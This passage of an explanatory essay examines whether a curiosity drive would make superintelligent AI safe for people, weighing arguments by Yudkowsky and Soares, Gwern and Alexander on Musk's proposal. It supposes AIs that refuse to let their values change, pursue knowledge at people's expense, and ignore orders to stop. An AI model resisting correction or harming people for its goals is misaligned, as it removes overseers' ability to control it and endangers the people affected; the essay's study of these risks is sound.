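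Yudkowsky and Soares also suggest that even an AI that starts with a curiosity drive might replace it with a more efficient calculation. This is plausible for a mere drive, which the AI might regard as we regard a craving for sugar, but much less plausible if the AI values discovery for its own sake. Elsewhere in the same essay, they argue that an AI that wants titanium cubes would refuse to become one that wants happiness, because there would then be fewer cubes. By the same reasoning, an AI that wanted discoveries would refuse to become one that made fewer of them. So if xAI managed to instil the curiosity that Musk wants, it would probably last.

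One commenter on Soares's essay expects powerful AIs to have curiosity drives unless people make a great effort to prevent it. A superintelligence could work out when something is worth investigating, but it has to be trained first, and a curiosity drive is a very effective way to do that. The drive adds a reward where the task gives none, so the system can improve by playing on its own. The Doom maze experiment supports this, since curious agents found the vest while agents without curiosity learned nothing from the distant starting rooms. Human history also suggests that a drive can become a value. Evolution gave people curiosity because it was useful, and they came to value it for itself. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that something similar could happen in language models, but expect the result to look quite different from human curiosity.

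The writer Gwern Branwen argued in another comment on the essay that AIs may not need the drive even during training. Animals are curious because of their particular limits. A kitten has to learn to hunt by playing because nobody can give it a copy of an adult cat's brain. A robot cat could start with a copy of a fully trained network and adjust to its own body within minutes, and robot cats could pool what they learn. They could also learn from the record of what people have already tried, including hundreds of thousands of years of video.

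Gwern adds that a group can explore well even if none of its members is curious. As in Thompson sampling, each robot can pick one theory at random and act as if it were certain that theory is true. Gwern says such a robot looks like the opposite of curious from the outside. Suppose treasure is in one of ten caves, all equally likely, and each of 100 robots picks a cave at random and digs there. The chance that nobody digs in the right cave is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000. Once one robot finds the treasure, every robot gets a copy of the answer.

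Gwern's argument shows that curiosity isn't necessary, while the other commenter argues that it is useful, and both could be right. Developers use whatever trains well. A single robot on a distant planet, or a system working on questions nobody has studied, has less to copy and may benefit more from a drive of its own. But neither argument supports Musk's case for safety, because developers who add curiosity to speed up training will aim it at whatever improves training, which need not include people.

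### Curiosity among other values

Most of these objections apply to an AI that cares about nothing except curiosity. Alexander thinks understanding the universe would be an admirable goal for an AI, as long as it isn't the whole plan for keeping people safe. Human scientists are often intensely curious, and most of them do no harm because they also care about other things.

Even a little concern for people could change what the AI does. Earth intercepts only about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light. An AI that wanted only knowledge might take that light along with the rest, because it has some small value. If the AI also cared slightly about people, it might leave us our sunlight, because it would be giving up so little.

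A slight concern for people would protect them only where the AI gave up almost nothing by leaving them alone. It might not stop an experiment that hurt people and taught the AI a lot. To rule out such experiments, the AI would have to care about people more than about the results, or follow a rule against harming them no matter how much it could learn by doing so.

The values Musk listed in 2025 don't include such a concern. Truth and curiosity are both about knowledge, and a love of beauty could lead an AI to preserve a coral reef and clear away a slum along with the people in it. Musk came closer in the interview with Patel, when he said he would tell Grok not to forget "to expand human consciousness". Mowshowitz calls this "profoundly unserious". The method is certainly thin, but it suggests that Musk doesn't rely on curiosity alone. The goal is also about how much human consciousness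 there is, so an AI could pursue it without making anyone's life better.

If people's safety depends on the AI having a separate concern for their welfare, the problems that curiosity was supposed to avoid come back. Somebody has to decide what counts as welfare, which is close to Musk's question about whose morality to use. Developers also have to train the AI to care about welfare and not something that looked the same during training.

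Alexander would postpone the choice by building AI that follows orders. Musk could then order it to be as curious as possible, and if it began cutting people up, he could tell it to stop. An AI built to be curious from the start would have no reason to listen. Musk would presumably answer, as he did in 2026, that nobody will be able to give orders to something so much more intelligent than people. If he is right, Alexander's safeguard would eventually fail, but nobody would be able to correct an AI with the wrong kind of curiosity either.
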